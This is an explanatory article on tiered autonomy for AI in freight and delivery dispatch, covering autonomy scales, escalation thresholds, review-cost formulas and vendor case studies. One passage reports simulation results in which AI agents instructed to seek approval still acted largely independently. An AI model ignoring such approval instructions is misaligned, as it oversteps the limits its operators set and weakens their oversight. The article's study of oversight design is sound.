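# Tiered autonomy for AI in logistics: which decisions software makes alone and which need human approval

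## Logistics decisions, autonomy tiers and the cost of asking a human

Under tiered autonomy, a logistics firm lets artificial intelligence make some decisions alone and requires a person to approve others. Software now plans delivery routes, assigns drivers, picks trucking companies and agrees freight rates, but firms seldom give it the same freedom for every task. They give each type of decision an autonomy tier, which sets how much the AI may do, from recommending an action to acting without approval. Together, the limits on the AI form its autonomy envelope, which may depend on the money or safety at risk, the service the customer expects and the region. When a decision falls outside the envelope, the software passes it to a person, which the industry calls escalation. Some limits, such as a maximum rate per load, are hard limits, which the system enforces and the AI cannot exceed.

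### The decisions behind one shipment

For example, a frozen-meal maker in Ohio might sell an $80,000 truckload to an online grocer near Atlanta. The maker is the shipper, the firm sending the goods. It owns no trucks, so it needs a carrier to move the goods, and it may pay a broker to find one. Ohio to Atlanta is a lane, a regular origin-destination pair, and several carriers have a track record on it. Someone has to choose one of them, or try a carrier without a record, and agree on a rate. The offer of the load to a carrier is called a tender. Once the carrier accepts, the tender becomes a commitment, so the carrier turns down other freight for that day, and a shipper that backs out often owes a fee for the unused truck.

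The carrier's dispatcher then assigns a driver who has enough legal driving hours left and a truck whose refrigeration works. If a crash closes the interstate in Tennessee, the dispatcher re-routes the truck. The grocer holds the shipper to a service level agreement (SLA), which promises a certain delivery performance and sets a penalty for late loads. If the truck is going to miss its slot, somebody must decide whether to propose a new time, and the grocer must decide whether to move the delivery windows it has offered to households. The next morning, the meals leave the warehouse in vans. Software puts each van's stops in order and rearranges them as traffic changes. Assigning loads and stops, and changing those assignments during the day, is called dispatch.

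| Decision | What it takes to undo it | Whom it commits |
|---|---|---|
| Order of stops | A new list on the driver's screen, until the van has passed the stop | Usually nobody outside the firm |
| Driver assignment | A swap before departure; a relay or a second truck afterwards | The driver, who may be self-employed |
| Re-routing | Turning back, at a cost in fuel and driving hours | Usually nobody outside the firm |
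| Carrier choice | Often a fee and a search for another truck; after pickup, recovery of the goods | The carrier |
| Rate | The other side's consent, once it has accepted | The carrier, and the shipper if a broker has quoted a price |
| Delivery promise | A second message, perhaps a penalty | The customer, who may have planned around it |

Timing matters as much as the type of decision. A dispatcher can reverse a driver assignment at no cost at six in the morning, but reversing it at noon, when the driver is 300 miles away, is very expensive.

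*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) scores AI agents, meaning software that takes actions as well as producing text, on twelve dimensions. One is action authority, which runs from read-only advice to full authority to execute transactions, and another is reversibility. Each dimension scores from 1 to 3, and a single 3 puts the whole agent in the high-risk tier, so that averaging cannot hide a serious risk. An agent that both sets the order of a van's stops and books carriers would be high-risk because of the bookings. This classification is useful for a company's register of risky systems but too coarse for deciding which of the agent's decisions should wait for a person.

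*Assured Autonomy* (Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2025) offers a scheme closer to freight practice. It treats commitment authority as a separate dimension and pairs it with the override structure, the arrangements under which a person can replace the AI's decision. An AI with wide scope for action may have no commitment authority. For example, it could compare forty carriers and draft the tender, but leave a planner to send it.

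### From recommending to acting alone

The scales behind autonomy tiers go back to research on underwater robots. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) reviewed how people remotely control the arms and sensors of undersea vehicles, and set out ten steps from a human working unaided to a computer working alone. *Automation* (2003), a US Federal Aviation Administration design standard, includes a plain-language version of the scale that can be applied to freight with little change.

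Suppose the interstate closes. At step 1 the dispatcher gets no help. At step 2 the software lists every available route, at step 3 it narrows the list to a few, and at step 4 it recommends one. At step 5 it sends the new route to the driver if the dispatcher approves, and at step 6 it sends the route unless the dispatcher vetoes it within a set time. From step 7 up, the software reroutes the driver without asking. It tells the dispatcher afterwards at step 7, only on request at step 8, and only if its own rules call for it at step 9. At step 10 it acts with no human intervention.

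The difference between steps 5 and 6 is large in a busy office. If the dispatcher is on the phone, the truck keeps driving towards the closed road at step 5 but takes another road at step 6.

A single number also cannot describe a job whose stages are automated to different degrees. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divided the work into gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, and each of these four stages can have its own level. A carrier could fully automate collecting truck positions and forecasting arrival times, but have software only recommend a route. Sheridan wrote in 2000 that people had taken the published level descriptions more seriously than he and others expected.

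More recent work starts from the person's job. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which an agent's design lets it operate without user involvement, and they name five levels after the role that remains for the user. In a search for a carrier, the roles would look like this:

- As an operator, the planner runs the search and calls on the AI for help with parts of it.
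- As a collaborator, the planner shares the work with the AI and can take over any piece of it.
- As a consultant, the planner answers questions, such as which carriers the shipper dislikes, while the AI leads.
- As an approver, the planner hears from the AI only when it meets an obstacle or reaches an action that needs sign-off.
- As an observer, the planner can read the logs and has an emergency off-switch, but no other control.

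The word "approver" can mislead because its meaning varies. At Sheridan and Verplank's step 5, a person approves every action, whereas Feng and colleagues' approver sees only the consequential ones, as in an autonomy envelope with escalation. Feng and colleagues leave open how an agent can reliably recognise a consequential action. A logistics firm can settle much of this in advance by listing decision types and money limits. Locus, which makes dispatch software, sells a scale with a separate tier for each dispatch decision.

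Feng and colleagues also argue that autonomy is a design choice, separate from capability. A booking agent with an excellent test record can still be made to wait for approval every time, while a simple program that sorts stops can run unattended. One principle for making that choice comes from the FAA standard, under which automation should at most suggest a preferred action (step 4) where uncertainty and risk are greater. Freight firms that followed this principle would require human approval for every booking with an untried carrier, and probably for every large rate. The principle is cautious, but it doesn't account for what firms lose by waiting for approval.

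### Permission, independence and the moment of review

A firm may permit an AI to do a great deal and then find that it hardly does anything without asking. Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment*, a paper on supply chains, keep the two things apart. Authority is the set of decisions that an agent may make. Autonomy is how independently the agent makes them in practice, and they measure it from logs of tasks. The consultation rate is the number of tasks on which the agent consulted somebody, divided by all its tasks. The initiative rate is the share of tasks that the agent generated itself, instead of receiving them from outside. The autonomy score combines the two:

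autonomy score = w₁ × initiative rate + w₂ × (1 − consultation rate), where the weights w₁ and w₂ add up to 1.

Suppose an agent completes 100 tasks, generates 40 of them itself and consults a planner on 25. If the shares of self-generated and unassisted tasks are weighted equally, its score is 0.5 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.575. The score measures independence but not stakes, so it would be the same whether the 75 unassisted tasks were changes to van stops or accepted tenders. A firm therefore also needs a list of the decisions the agent may make alone.

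Trumpler and colleagues also give a reason to check the logs. In 240 runs of a simulated supply chain, they varied the instructions to one company's AI agent, from forbidding it to carry out its own suggestions without approval to telling it to operate fully independently. Scores still clustered near the top, with a mean of 0.83 out of a possible 1 and only a few low values. This suggests that written instructions are a weak restraint, though half of the measure concerns initiative rather than consultation. Dai and colleagues argue more generally that prompts are not enforceable constraints. A ceiling on freight rates should therefore be enforced in the code that transmits the tender, where the AI cannot bypass it.

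Human involvement also differs in timing. A planner can approve an action beforehand, monitor actions as they happen and intervene, or review the log the next day. Liu and colleagues assign their lowest autonomy risk score to agents that need a human involved in every action, the middle score to agents that act while a human can intervene, and the highest to agents with no real-time oversight. The value of monitoring depends on whether the planner notices a mistake while it is still cheap to undo. The planner may have half an hour to fix a bad stop order, but a tender may cost money to reverse as soon as it is accepted. Next-day review comes too late to help the affected load, but it can show that a limit is too loose before the next hundred loads go out.

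According to the FAA standard, people's attention declines continuously while they monitor a system. This vigilance decrement has been observed in experts as well as novices. Watching for rare faults takes considerable mental effort, and the decline is worst, according to the standard, at around eight in the morning, about when many delivery vans leave the depot. When people approve automated decisions, they tend to accept them without cross-checking, even when other information contradicts them, so a signature on a booking is poor evidence that anyone examined it. The standard's term for this tendency is automation bias, and Feng and colleagues raise the same concern as rubber-stamping.

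### When a review is worth its cost

Engineers faced this choice decades ago in machines that sort patterns into classes, such as printed marks into letters. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the best rule for when such a machine should decline to answer and showed how its errors fall as it declines more often. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* (2023) credits Chow with the cost-based version of this approach. Declining to answer suits cases like the tumour diagnosis that Bartlett and Wegkamp (2008) describe, where a mistake has severe consequences and a reliable answer takes scientific expertise.

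The same reasoning gives a rule for escalation. Let p be the chance that the AI's decision is wrong, L the loss if a wrong decision goes ahead, and c the cost of a review, including the reviewer's time and the delay. If the AI acts alone, the expected loss is p × L. If the reviewer corrects every error, asking costs only c. The firm should then ask whenever p × L exceeds c, or equivalently when p exceeds c/L, the threshold in Chow's rule.

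Reviewers miss things, however. Let q be the chance that the reviewer catches and corrects an error. Asking now costs c plus the expected loss from errors that the reviewer misses, p × (1 − q) × L. It is the cheaper course when

p × L > c + p × (1 − q) × L,

which simplifies to

**p × q × L > c.**

The frozen meals example gives two cases, with illustrative figures. In Atlanta, the software proposes moving one household's parcel to a later place in the van's round. The chance of a mistake is 2%, a dispatcher would catch 80% of mistakes, and each mistake costs $15 in extra driving and a credit to the customer. A review therefore saves an average of $0.24 (2% × 80% × $15) but costs $3. Over 10,000 such changes, the firm would spend $30,000 on reviews to prevent $2,400 of losses. Reviews would break even only if the chance of a mistake reached 25%.

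In Ohio, the software proposes giving the whole refrigerated load to an untried carrier. If there is a 5% chance that the load will be lost, and the reviewer, who can telephone the carrier and check its insurance, catches half of the bad choices, the review prevents an expected loss of $2,000 (5% × 50% × $80,000) and costs $40. The review is worth its cost whenever the chance of loss exceeds 0.1%. It is still worthwhile even though this reviewer is much less reliable than the one who checks the parcel.

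Being able to undo a decision lowers L. Suppose monitoring reveals 70% of bad carrier choices before pickup, when backing out costs $250. The expected loss from a bad choice is then 70% × $250 + 30% × $80,000 = $24,175. This reduces the value of prior approval by more than two thirds, from $2,000 to about $604, which is still far more than the approval costs.

#### Reviewers who spoil good decisions

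So far the reviewer can only help. Real reviewers also replace sound decisions with worse ones, and Feng and colleagues raise the possibility that user involvement can lower the quality of a result, for example when the information is too complex for the user to follow. Let r be the chance that a reviewer spoils a correct decision, and M the loss when that happens. The rule becomes

p × q × L > c + (1 − p) × r × M.

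The new term can be large because most decisions are correct, so the reviewer has many more chances to spoil a good decision than to fix a bad one. In the parcel example, if the dispatcher spoils 5% of correct stop changes at $15 each, the expected damage is 98% × 5% × $15, or about $0.74, against a benefit of $0.24. Review would therefore lose money even if the dispatcher's time cost nothing. This dispatcher catches four errors in five and leaves 95% of good decisions alone, yet only about a quarter of the overrides would improve the outcome. That fraction is the override correctness, and a firm has to measure it to know whether its reviewers help. Researchers have studied such overrides among UPS drivers and Alibaba warehouse packers.

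For the refrigerated load, the value of review depends heavily on what kind of mistake the reviewer makes. A reviewer who wrongly rejects a reliable new carrier and books a proven one for $300 more does little harm. Even if that happens to one sound choice in five, the expected cost is 95% × 20% × $300 = $57, and review is still well worth having. If the mistaken override instead leads to the loss of the load, a spoiling rate above about 2.6% cancels the benefit of review. A firm can limit this risk by letting reviewers replace the AI's carrier only with one from an approved list.

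As AI becomes more accurate, reviewers find it harder to improve on its decisions. Suppose that spoiling a right decision costs as much as leaving a wrong one uncorrected, and that the review itself is free. If the AI's error rate is p, reviewers must be (1 − p)/p times as likely to fix a wrong decision as to spoil a right one just to break even. That ratio is 19 when the AI errs in 5% of cases, 49 at 2% and 999 at 0.1%. Reviewers who perform as well as before can therefore start to do more harm than good as the software improves.

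#### Queues, rare disasters and what the average leaves out

The cost c also depends on how many requests a planner receives. A planner who gets three a day can answer each within minutes. At three hundred a day, the queue grows, the truck on offer takes another load, and the planner starts approving requests without checking them. More escalation therefore raises c and lowers q. Dai and colleagues recommend setting escalation thresholds by explicitly trading off missed problems, false alarms, delay and the reviewers' workload. The FAA standard warns that people ignore or switch off an alarm that is seldom true, and at an error rate of 2%, 49 of every 50 requests concern a sound decision. When reviewers are scarce, it makes sense to give them the decisions with the highest expected saving per minute of their time, even if that leaves out some requests that would pass the test on their own.

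A more serious objection is that the rule relies on averages. It treats a hundred losses of $800 and one loss of $80,000 as equal, though a small broker may survive only the smaller losses. It also evaluates each decision as if errors were independent. If the AI copies a wrong temperature setting to 200 loads, the loss is $16 million, but the rule would have valued each approval at far less. Dai and colleagues argue that expected performance is a weak guide in high-stakes operations because rare conditions can account for most of the harm. I think this calls for hard limits that apply regardless of the rule's result, such as a cap on how many loads the AI may give to untried carriers in one day.

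### Why stated confidence is a poor guide to p

Many AI systems attach a confidence score to each decision, and a language model will produce a percentage on request. Subtracting this score from 100% gives a usable value for p in the rule only if the scores are calibrated, which means that about 95% of the decisions with a score of 95% turn out to be right.

The AI's confidence in the untried carrier for the refrigerated load is 99.95%. If that score is accurate, p is 0.05% and a review is worth $20. The review costs $40, so the software books the carrier without human approval. But if decisions with that score actually fail 5% of the time, the firm has skipped a review worth $2,000. Miscalibration matters less for the parcel, because its threshold is 25% and confusing an error rate of 2% with one of 10% doesn't change the decision. Larger potential losses raise the confidence needed to skip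 a review towards 100%, where a small overstatement of confidence has the greatest effect.

Those scores are also the hardest to verify. A firm can group past decisions by stated confidence, count how many in each group turned out right, and correct the scores accordingly. But to be 95% sure that a failure rate is below 0.1%, it needs roughly 3,000 comparable decisions without a failure. A fleet may make that many ordinary stop changes in a morning, but booking that many refrigerated loads with new carriers may take years, by which time the mix of carriers will have changed.

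Chow's rule assumes that the probabilities are known. Later work in pattern recognition found that when they are imperfect estimates, separate thresholds for each class can give a better trade-off between errors and rejections than a single threshold. Logistics firms set different limits for stop changes and carriers for commercial reasons, and this finding gives a technical argument for doing so.

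A firm also cannot estimate p from its agreement rate, the share of recommendations that people approve unchanged, because an inattentive reviewer approves most recommendations whether the AI is good or bad. When a reviewer overrides the AI, the firm sees the result of the reviewer's choice but has to estimate how the AI's choice would have turned out. Conditions also change, so scores that were accurate in a quiet spring may be far off during a port strike. Dai and colleagues conclude that delegated decision rights should depend on continued monitoring and on people who are ready to override, and not on the model's confidence alone. For a carrier with no record, a better starting figure for p is the failure rate of other newcomers on their first loads, which a shipper or broker can calculate from its own files.

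## Locus: a separate autonomy tier for each dispatch decision

Locus sells dispatch software to retailers, parcel companies and other firms that run delivery fleets. Each customer can set a separate autonomy tier for each type of decision. Ingka Investments, the investment arm of the largest IKEA retailer, bought Locus in October 2025. According to Ingka Group, IKEA had previously relied on several outside providers for this kind of software. The group also says Locus will stay operationally independent and keep serving other companies.

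### One product, several scales

Locus' *AI Dispatch Autonomy Levels* sets out a scale from 0 to 5, loosely modelled on the levels that engineers use for self-driving cars:

- **Level 0, manual:** dispatchers make every decision and the software only supplies reports.
- **Level 1, assisted:** the software recommends and a dispatcher approves each action.
- **Level 2, conditional:** the software carries out routine decisions within set limits and escalates the rest.
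- **Level 3, high:** the software carries out most operational decisions and people handle exceptions.
- **Level 4, full operational:** the software acts across all types of decision, while people set policy, audit the results and can override.
- **Level 5, theoretical:** nobody is involved. Locus advises against aiming for this.

*Human-in-the-Loop vs Full Autonomy* (Bhattacharya, 2026), a Locus publication, describes the product's four autonomy settings. Customers choose one for each type of decision. Suppose a driver falls behind and two stops would fit better in another van.

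| Setting | What the software does with the two stops | Nearest level |
|---|---|---|
| Recommend | Proposes the move and waits | 1 |
| Act and notify | Moves them and alerts the dispatcher, who can step in | No exact match; 2 is closest |
| Act within bounds | Moves them if the change meets the limits, and otherwise asks | 2 or 3 |
| Act alone | Moves them without asking | 4 |

The match is loose because the 0–5 scale combines how freely the software can make one decision with how much of the whole operation runs without approval. The phrase "most operational decisions" cannot describe a single decision such as the order of stops. For one type of decision, moving from Level 2 to Level 3 means loosening the limits.

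Locus also publishes scales that conflict with this one. *AI-Driven Dispatch and Allocation* (Anas T, 2026) uses five levels. At Level 2 the software waits for approval, and at Level 5 it adjusts its own parameters within a policy. The Locus home page has three levels, and at L2 the software acts without approval inside its limits. A buyer who asks for "Level 2" could therefore get either behaviour, so the contract should describe what the software may do instead of citing a number.

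### Which decisions get which tier

Bhattacharya sorts decisions by stakes, reversibility, the software's confidence and the novelty of the situation. Sinha (2026), in *Which Dispatch Decisions Should Your AI Make?*, replaces novelty with frequency, and relies on urgency to justify automatic re-routing. Locus assigns the main dispatch decisions to these tiers on the 0–5 scale:

| Decision | Level | Locus's reason |
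|---|---|---|
| Routine assignment | 3–4 | The pattern is familiar and the consequences are limited |
| Re-optimizing routes during the day | 2–4 | Safe while constraints are stable, unless cost or the SLA suffers |
| Reallocating capacity | 2 | One change affects many drivers, customers and commitments |
| Customer notices | 1–2 | A bad notice does more harm than a good one does good |
| Regulated loads | 1 | Compliance and liability require an accountable person |
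| Major disruption | 1 | The response requires human judgment |

Routine assignment passes every test until the vans leave. Before then, a mistake wastes a few minutes, and the software has many records of the same driver on the same streets. A swap is much more disruptive after departure, so the limits should also depend on whether the van has left.

Urgency is the strongest argument for letting software re-optimize routes on its own. Sinha points out that a new route loses value by the minute, so waiting for approval can delay a good decision until it is too late. The software should therefore act alone within limits on delivery windows, vehicle capacity and driving hours.

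Capacity reallocation is harder to assign to a tier. Sinha describes it as largely reversible and says that software usually gets it right, yet Locus keeps it at Level 2 because the effects of a single change spread across the network. This counts against Anas T's claim that reversibility almost entirely predicts a decision's starting tier. Sinha proposes letting the software handle small changes and escalating those that affect many routes.

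Locus holds back customer notices because a wrong one causes anxiety and phone calls, while a correct one brings no visible reward. But this ignores the harm of sending no notice. If a van is certain to be two hours late, the customer is better off knowing at 1:30 than at 3:45. Nobody can unsend a message, so a person may still need to approve a new delivery promise, but a warning about a delay that has already happened needs less caution.

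None of the five tests explains why regulated loads belong at Level 1. A route for hazardous goods may be routine, and it is easy to redraw before departure. Locus wants a named person to be accountable for the decision, which is a different aim from improving it. Human approval may even be the weaker safeguard for rules that software can check. Sinha argues that firms should have software enforce the rules on driver assignments instead of relying on a person to catch violations. A firm could do the same for regulated loads, with software enforcing a hard limit on driving hours and a person approving matters of interpretation, such as whether customs papers match the goods.

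In a major disruption, high stakes and novelty favour human approval, but urgency favours automation. A blizzard can produce hundreds of approval requests just when dispatchers are busiest. People could set the priorities, such as medicines before furniture, and let the software apply them to each van. That would keep human judgment where Locus wants it without requiring approval for every stop.

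#### Confidence scores and rival products

Locus's publications differ on whether high confidence is enough for software to act alone. According to the home page, L3 software acts autonomously based on its confidence. Sinha (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Logistics*, argues that irreversible actions, promises to customers, spending above a threshold and anything with regulatory exposure should go to a person however confident the software is. Sinha's argument is stronger because a confidence threshold doesn't stop mistakes that the software is confident about.

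FieldCamp makes software that sends technicians to jobs. Its *Automate Daily Dispatch* recommends accepting an assignment automatically if the confidence score is at least 70 out of 100, the technician has the right skills and the job adds no more than 20 minutes' driving to the optimal route. *Accepting or Rejecting AI Dispatch Suggestions* gives a default threshold of 85% for another automatic mode, which never accepts overlapping appointments. Neither threshold shows how often the software is wrong, but the skills and travel limits work even if the score is unreliable.

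Two rival products also treat commitments to outsiders more cautiously than internal changes. In FieldCamp's *Dispatch Assistants (AI Agents)*, an optional safeguard lets the software prepare assignments but requires approval for customer notifications. Numeo, which sells dispatch software to trucking firms, has a supervised mode where the software gathers load details and market rates and the dispatcher controls bookings.

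### Three decisions in New York

Locus illustrates its tiers with three decisions that a logistics provider might face within an hour.

The software assigns a 3:15 p.m. stop in Brooklyn to Martinez, a driver who covers that territory three days a week. Locus would let it do so without approval. If Martinez's van is full or his shift is about to end, a hard limit can block the assignment more reliably than a dispatcher skimming a list. A review would almost certainly cost more than the mistakes it prevented.

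A vehicle breaks down on the Long Island Expressway, and the software proposes rebalancing four routes. The breakdown affects 47 customer commitments worth about $80,000 in revenue. Locus says this may need escalation, but Sinha would let the software spread one vehicle's work across others with spare capacity. Both positions fit Level 2 but differ on where to set the limit.

The $80,000 also overstates the value of a review, because the breakdown has already put those deliveries at risk. The review is worth only the difference between the dispatcher's plan and the software's. The average delivery commitment is worth about $1,700, so if the dispatcher rescues two more deliveries than the software would have, the review saves $3,400 in revenue. But the delay loses $5,100 if three other deliveries miss their windows while the plan waits for review.

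Suppose a warehouse delay pushes a customer's Saturday delivery window from 2–4 p.m. to 4–6 p.m. A customer who planned to leave at four will miss the delivery. Locus would require approval or strict limits on what the software may send. A dispatcher who learns of the delay on Thursday has time to phone the customer and offer Sunday instead, but at 1:30 p.m. on Saturday, waiting for approval could use up most of the time left to warn the customer.

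### Adding customers and regions

Locus advises buyers to ask whether a product's thresholds can vary by customer, region, fleet type and SLA. The illustrative policy below covers two SLA classes, standard and priority, and two regions, New York and Rotterdam. "Ask" means a person must approve the action, and order values are in dollars.

| Decision | Standard | Priority | New York | Rotterdam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
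| Routine assignment | Act alone | Act alone | Act alone | Act if no courier loses over 30 minutes' work |
| Re-optimization | Act if stops stay in their windows | Act if no stop moves over 15 minutes | Act if shifts end on time | Act if shifts end on time |
| Capacity reallocation | Act up to 5 routes and $100,000 | Act up to 2 routes and $25,000 | Act up to 6 routes | Act up to 3 routes |
| Changed delivery window | Act and notify, up to 1 hour | Ask | Act and notify, up to 2 hours | Act and notify, up to 1 hour |
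| Regulated load | Ask | Ask | Ask | Ask |
| Major disruption | Ask | Ask | Ask | Ask |

The software may act without approval only if the action meets every limit for the customers and region involved. For example, a 90-minute change to a standard customer's window in New York is within the regional limit but exceeds the limit for standard customers, so the software has to ask for approval.

The courier rule in Rotterdam responds to an EU directive on platform work, which member states had to put into national law by 2 December 2026. Locus explains that the directive requires people with the necessary knowledge, skills and authority to oversee automated decisions that substantially affect working conditions. Oversight doesn't have to mean approving every assignment, so this imaginary firm chose the 30-minute limit itself. DelivApp, another delivery product, has a simpler regional limit.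 It either rejects orders from outside the delivery area automatically or requires a dispatcher to approve them, depending on the firm's settings.

These have to be hard limits. Locus' *Governance Layer for Autonomous Logistics Agents* recommends that software act within its limits, flag decisions at those limits and escalate decisions beyond them. An action that would break a policy should fail safely instead of going ahead.

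#### The breakdown reaches the queue

Suppose the van breaks down at 1:00 p.m. and six of the 47 commitments are to priority customers. By 1:05 the software has a plan that changes four routes. The plan is within the standard limits and the New York limit, but it exceeds the priority limit of two routes, so the software sends it to a person for approval. If all 47 customers had been standard, the software would have acted immediately. In Rotterdam the plan would have needed approval either way, because it exceeds the regional limit of three routes.

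According to Anas T, approval needs a defined approver, a time window and a rule for what happens if nobody answers. Approval usually fails because that last rule is missing and unanswered requests "queue silently". FieldCamp's *Never Miss a Suggestion* describes how suggestions can pile up until some jobs have been pending for two days without anyone noticing.

In this case, the request goes to the New York duty dispatcher with a deadline of 1:15. The screen shows the affected customers, the software's plan and the limit that plan exceeds. The dispatcher can approve, reject or change the plan.

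If the dispatcher hasn't answered by 1:15, the software carries out a smaller plan that meets every limit. It moves the 12 deliveries with the earliest windows, worth about $20,400, to two nearby vans and refers the other 35 to the regional manager, who has until 1:30 to decide. If the manager doesn't answer either, those 35 stay unassigned and the software phones the next person on the rota. The software doesn't treat silence as approval of the full plan because the dispatcher would then have only a veto, as at step 6 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale. Nor does it treat silence as rejection, which would strand all 47 deliveries if nobody was watching the screen.

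The two-route limit must apply to the total number of routes the software changes in response to this breakdown. Otherwise, it could change two routes at 1:15 and two more at 1:16, completing the four-route plan without approval.

Escalations come in bursts, so Sinha recommends a rota with a named owner and a set response time instead of shifts sized for a steady flow. The strictest-rule policy adds to the load, because six priority deliveries can hold up 41 standard ones. The firm could let the software move the standard deliveries first, but only if it reserves enough van space for the six priority ones.

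### What the log must record

If a priority customer complains about a late delivery, the firm has to reconstruct what happened. A record of who clicked "approve" isn't enough for that, as Sinha notes. Locus' *Logistics Orchestration Governance* recommends keeping the inputs, constraints, alternatives, reasoning, action and consequences of each decision. For the breakdown, the log would need to include:

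- the position, load and remaining driving hours of every van at 1:05, as the software saw them;
- the type of decision, the tier and limits in force, and the limit that triggered escalation;
- the proposed plan, the alternatives that the software rejected and its reasons;
- the dispatcher's name, when the request arrived, the deadline and any response;
- the smaller plan that ran by default at 1:15, and any later override with its reason;
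- which of the 47 customers received their goods on time.

The log has to keep rejected plans so that the firm can later compare them with the dispatcher's plans and judge whether the overrides helped. It also has to preserve the old limits when somebody changes them, or a decision from March might appear to break a rule that the firm introduced in June. Bhattacharya recommends an unalterable, time-stamped record for this reason. Anas T adds that if the software can adjust its own parameters, the log must record every adjustment too.

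Supervisors cannot detect a limit that is too loose from logs of escalated cases alone, because the software never escalates the mistakes that such a limit lets through. Sinha therefore recommends that they also review a sample of decisions that the software made without approval.

### When one decision waits for another

If a firm automates re-routing but still requires approval for customer notices, customers may see little improvement. Suppose a dispatcher takes 15 minutes to re-route a van, and the notice of the new delivery window then waits 40 minutes for approval. Software that re-routes in one minute cuts the re-routing time by 93%, but the total time until the customer is told falls by only about a quarter, from 55 minutes to 41. By then, the van may already be on its way to someone who expects it at a different time.

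Sinha (2026), in *Logistics Orchestration Autonomy is a Portfolio, Not a Single Level in 2026*, argues that linked decisions limit one another, so a system's effective autonomy is no higher than that of its least autonomous linked part. Sinha calls this the interdependency trap. Faster decisions can also create more manual work. If automated dispatch creates 20 exceptions an hour and staff can resolve 12, then 32 are waiting after four hours, which is more than two and a half hours' work.

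Sinha's rule is too strong as a general claim. A new route that keeps every stop within its promised window doesn't need a customer notice, so the firm gets the full benefit of the faster decision. If nine in ten re-routes are like this, slow approval of notices affects only one in ten. To find out how much a manual step slows it down, a firm has to count how often one decision triggers another.

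Sinha recommends raising the autonomy of linked decisions together, or at least close in time. For example, the policy table could let the software send an approved message template whenever it moves a standard delivery by up to an hour. For priority customers, whose notices need approval, the software could first look for a route that doesn't change their delivery windows. If it can't find one, it should request approval for the route and the notice together, so that the dispatcher doesn't approve a new arrival time that the customer never hears about.

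### What Locus reports from its customers

Several of Locus's publications cite a deployment at an unnamed Fortune 50 parcel company with more than 4,500 drivers. Locus's *Fortune 50 Parcel Leader Autonomously Runs All-Mile Logistics Across North America* reports that the weekly "execution rate" rose from 75% to 92% across 51 sites. Locus doesn't define that rate or report how similar sites performed without the software, and the parcel company was introducing a new freight platform at the time. Locus also reports more than $14 million of unused capacity across 25 sites. An analysis of one site found $565,000, and that amount was multiplied by 25.

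A second case has a named customer. Siam Makro is a Thai wholesaler with more than 160 stores, and its planners now set policies and review exceptions instead of building each store's dispatch plan by hand. Locus' *Makro’s First-Ever Automated Dispatch in 37 Years of Logistics* gives these results:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Daily dispatch planning per store | 2 hours | Under 30 minutes |
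| Orders per rider per day | 10–15 | 18–20 |
| Orders per year | 6.4 million | 13.8 million |
| Deliveries meeting the SLA | Under 85% | Just over 86% |

Locus also reports a 16.7% cut in logistics costs, worth about $1.2 million. This implies an original cost of about $7.2 million, which seems low for a network of this size, so the saving may cover only some of the stores.

Planning became much faster, but service barely improved. Keeping service steady while orders more than doubled is still an achievement, though the on-time rate is far below the 99.5% that Locus advertises on its home page. The growth in orders also makes the productivity gain hard to interpret, because riders can deliver more parcels per day when customers are closer together.

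Other suppliers worked on the same operation. CP AXTRA, Makro's parent company, says a pick-and-pack system developed with the Chinese logistics firm Cainiao improved picking and packing efficiency by 140% across Makro stores. LogiNext, a competitor of Locus, has also announced improvements in order assignment and routing at Makro. Locus quotes a Makro manager who praises its role in the company's growth, but the manager doesn't compare stores with and without the software.

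Neither case isolates the effect of the tiers. To show that effect, Locus would have to report how many decisions the software made at each setting and how well comparable decisions turned out with and without approval. User reviews published by Gartner in early 2024 are independent of Locus, but they are mixed and concern tracking and ease of use. Locus's market statistics are also unreliable. It credits Feng and colleagues' paper with a finding that 65% of enterprises using AI agents see unclear autonomy rules as a top barrier to expansion, but the paper is a conceptual essay with no survey of enterprises.

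## Chain and project44: booking carriers and negotiating rates within set limits

Most of the decisions that Locus automates are internal to the firm that runs the vans. Booking a carrier commits another company, and backing out often costs money. Two products launched in 2026 still let software make such commitments without approval. Chain sells a booking agent to brokers, and project44 sells a procurement agent to shippers. Both limit the price the software may agree to and the carriers it may use.

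### Chain: routine loads for brokers

Chain began with software for tracking shipments and now serves more than 90 brokerages. According to the trade publication FreightWaves, its Autopilot Booking Agent handles a load as follows:

1. It collects carriers' offers from email and from load boards, the online marketplaces where brokers advertise freight.
2. It verifies each carrier through links to compliance services.
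3. It negotiates the rate, mostly by email and text, within price limits that the broker has set.
4. It writes the booking into the broker's transportation management system, which holds the firm's loads, rates and carriers.
5. If the negotiation goes outside the limits, it escalates the load to an employee.

Kevin Coomes, Chain's chief revenue officer, says customers generally keep people involved with high-value freight, hazardous materials and other specialized loads, and let the software book routine lanes with carriers they trust. This fits the rule for when a review is worthwhile. Expensive goods increase the loss from a bad choice, and specialized loads make one more likely because fewer carriers have the right equipment. A mistake with hazardous materials can also injure people.

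Chain's early customers aim to automate 20–40% of routine loads. Coomes asks whether an employee who handles 100 loads a day could then handle 150. If the software books 40% of the 150, it leaves 90 for the employee. If it books 20%, it leaves 120, more than the employee handles now. The remaining loads are also harder on average, because the software takes the easy ones. If half of a broker's freight is difficult to cover, as Coomes suggests, 40% of routine loads is only 20% of all loads.

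Software does much more once the rate is settled. FreightCaviar's *84% of Loads. Zero Human Touches* (2026), a piece of contributed content, reports that 84% of loads at the brokerage Kingsgate Logistics need no human involvement after booking. Freight Hero, a startup profiled in PYMNTS's *Freight Brokers Want AI That Shows Up Already Working* (2026), takes over a shipment only after the broker and carrier have confirmed the rate. The comparison with Chain is rough because Kingsgate's figure is a reported result and Chain's is a goal, but a tracking message is easier to correct than a booking.

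### project44: contracts and awards for shippers

In February, project44 (2026) announced its AI Freight Procurement Agent, which compares a shipper's contract rates with market rates and looks for lanes where the shipper could save money. It can then run a mini-bid, a small competition among carriers. It evaluates the carriers on cost, transit time and reliability, and either recommends a winner or awards the freight, depending on the customer's rules.

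Customers decide how much authority the agent has by setting rate thresholds, eligible carriers and contract parameters. Within those limits it can negotiate renewals alone. For new carriers, expanded lanes and spot loads (one-off loads priced at the current market rate), it gives the procurement team an analysis and a recommendation.

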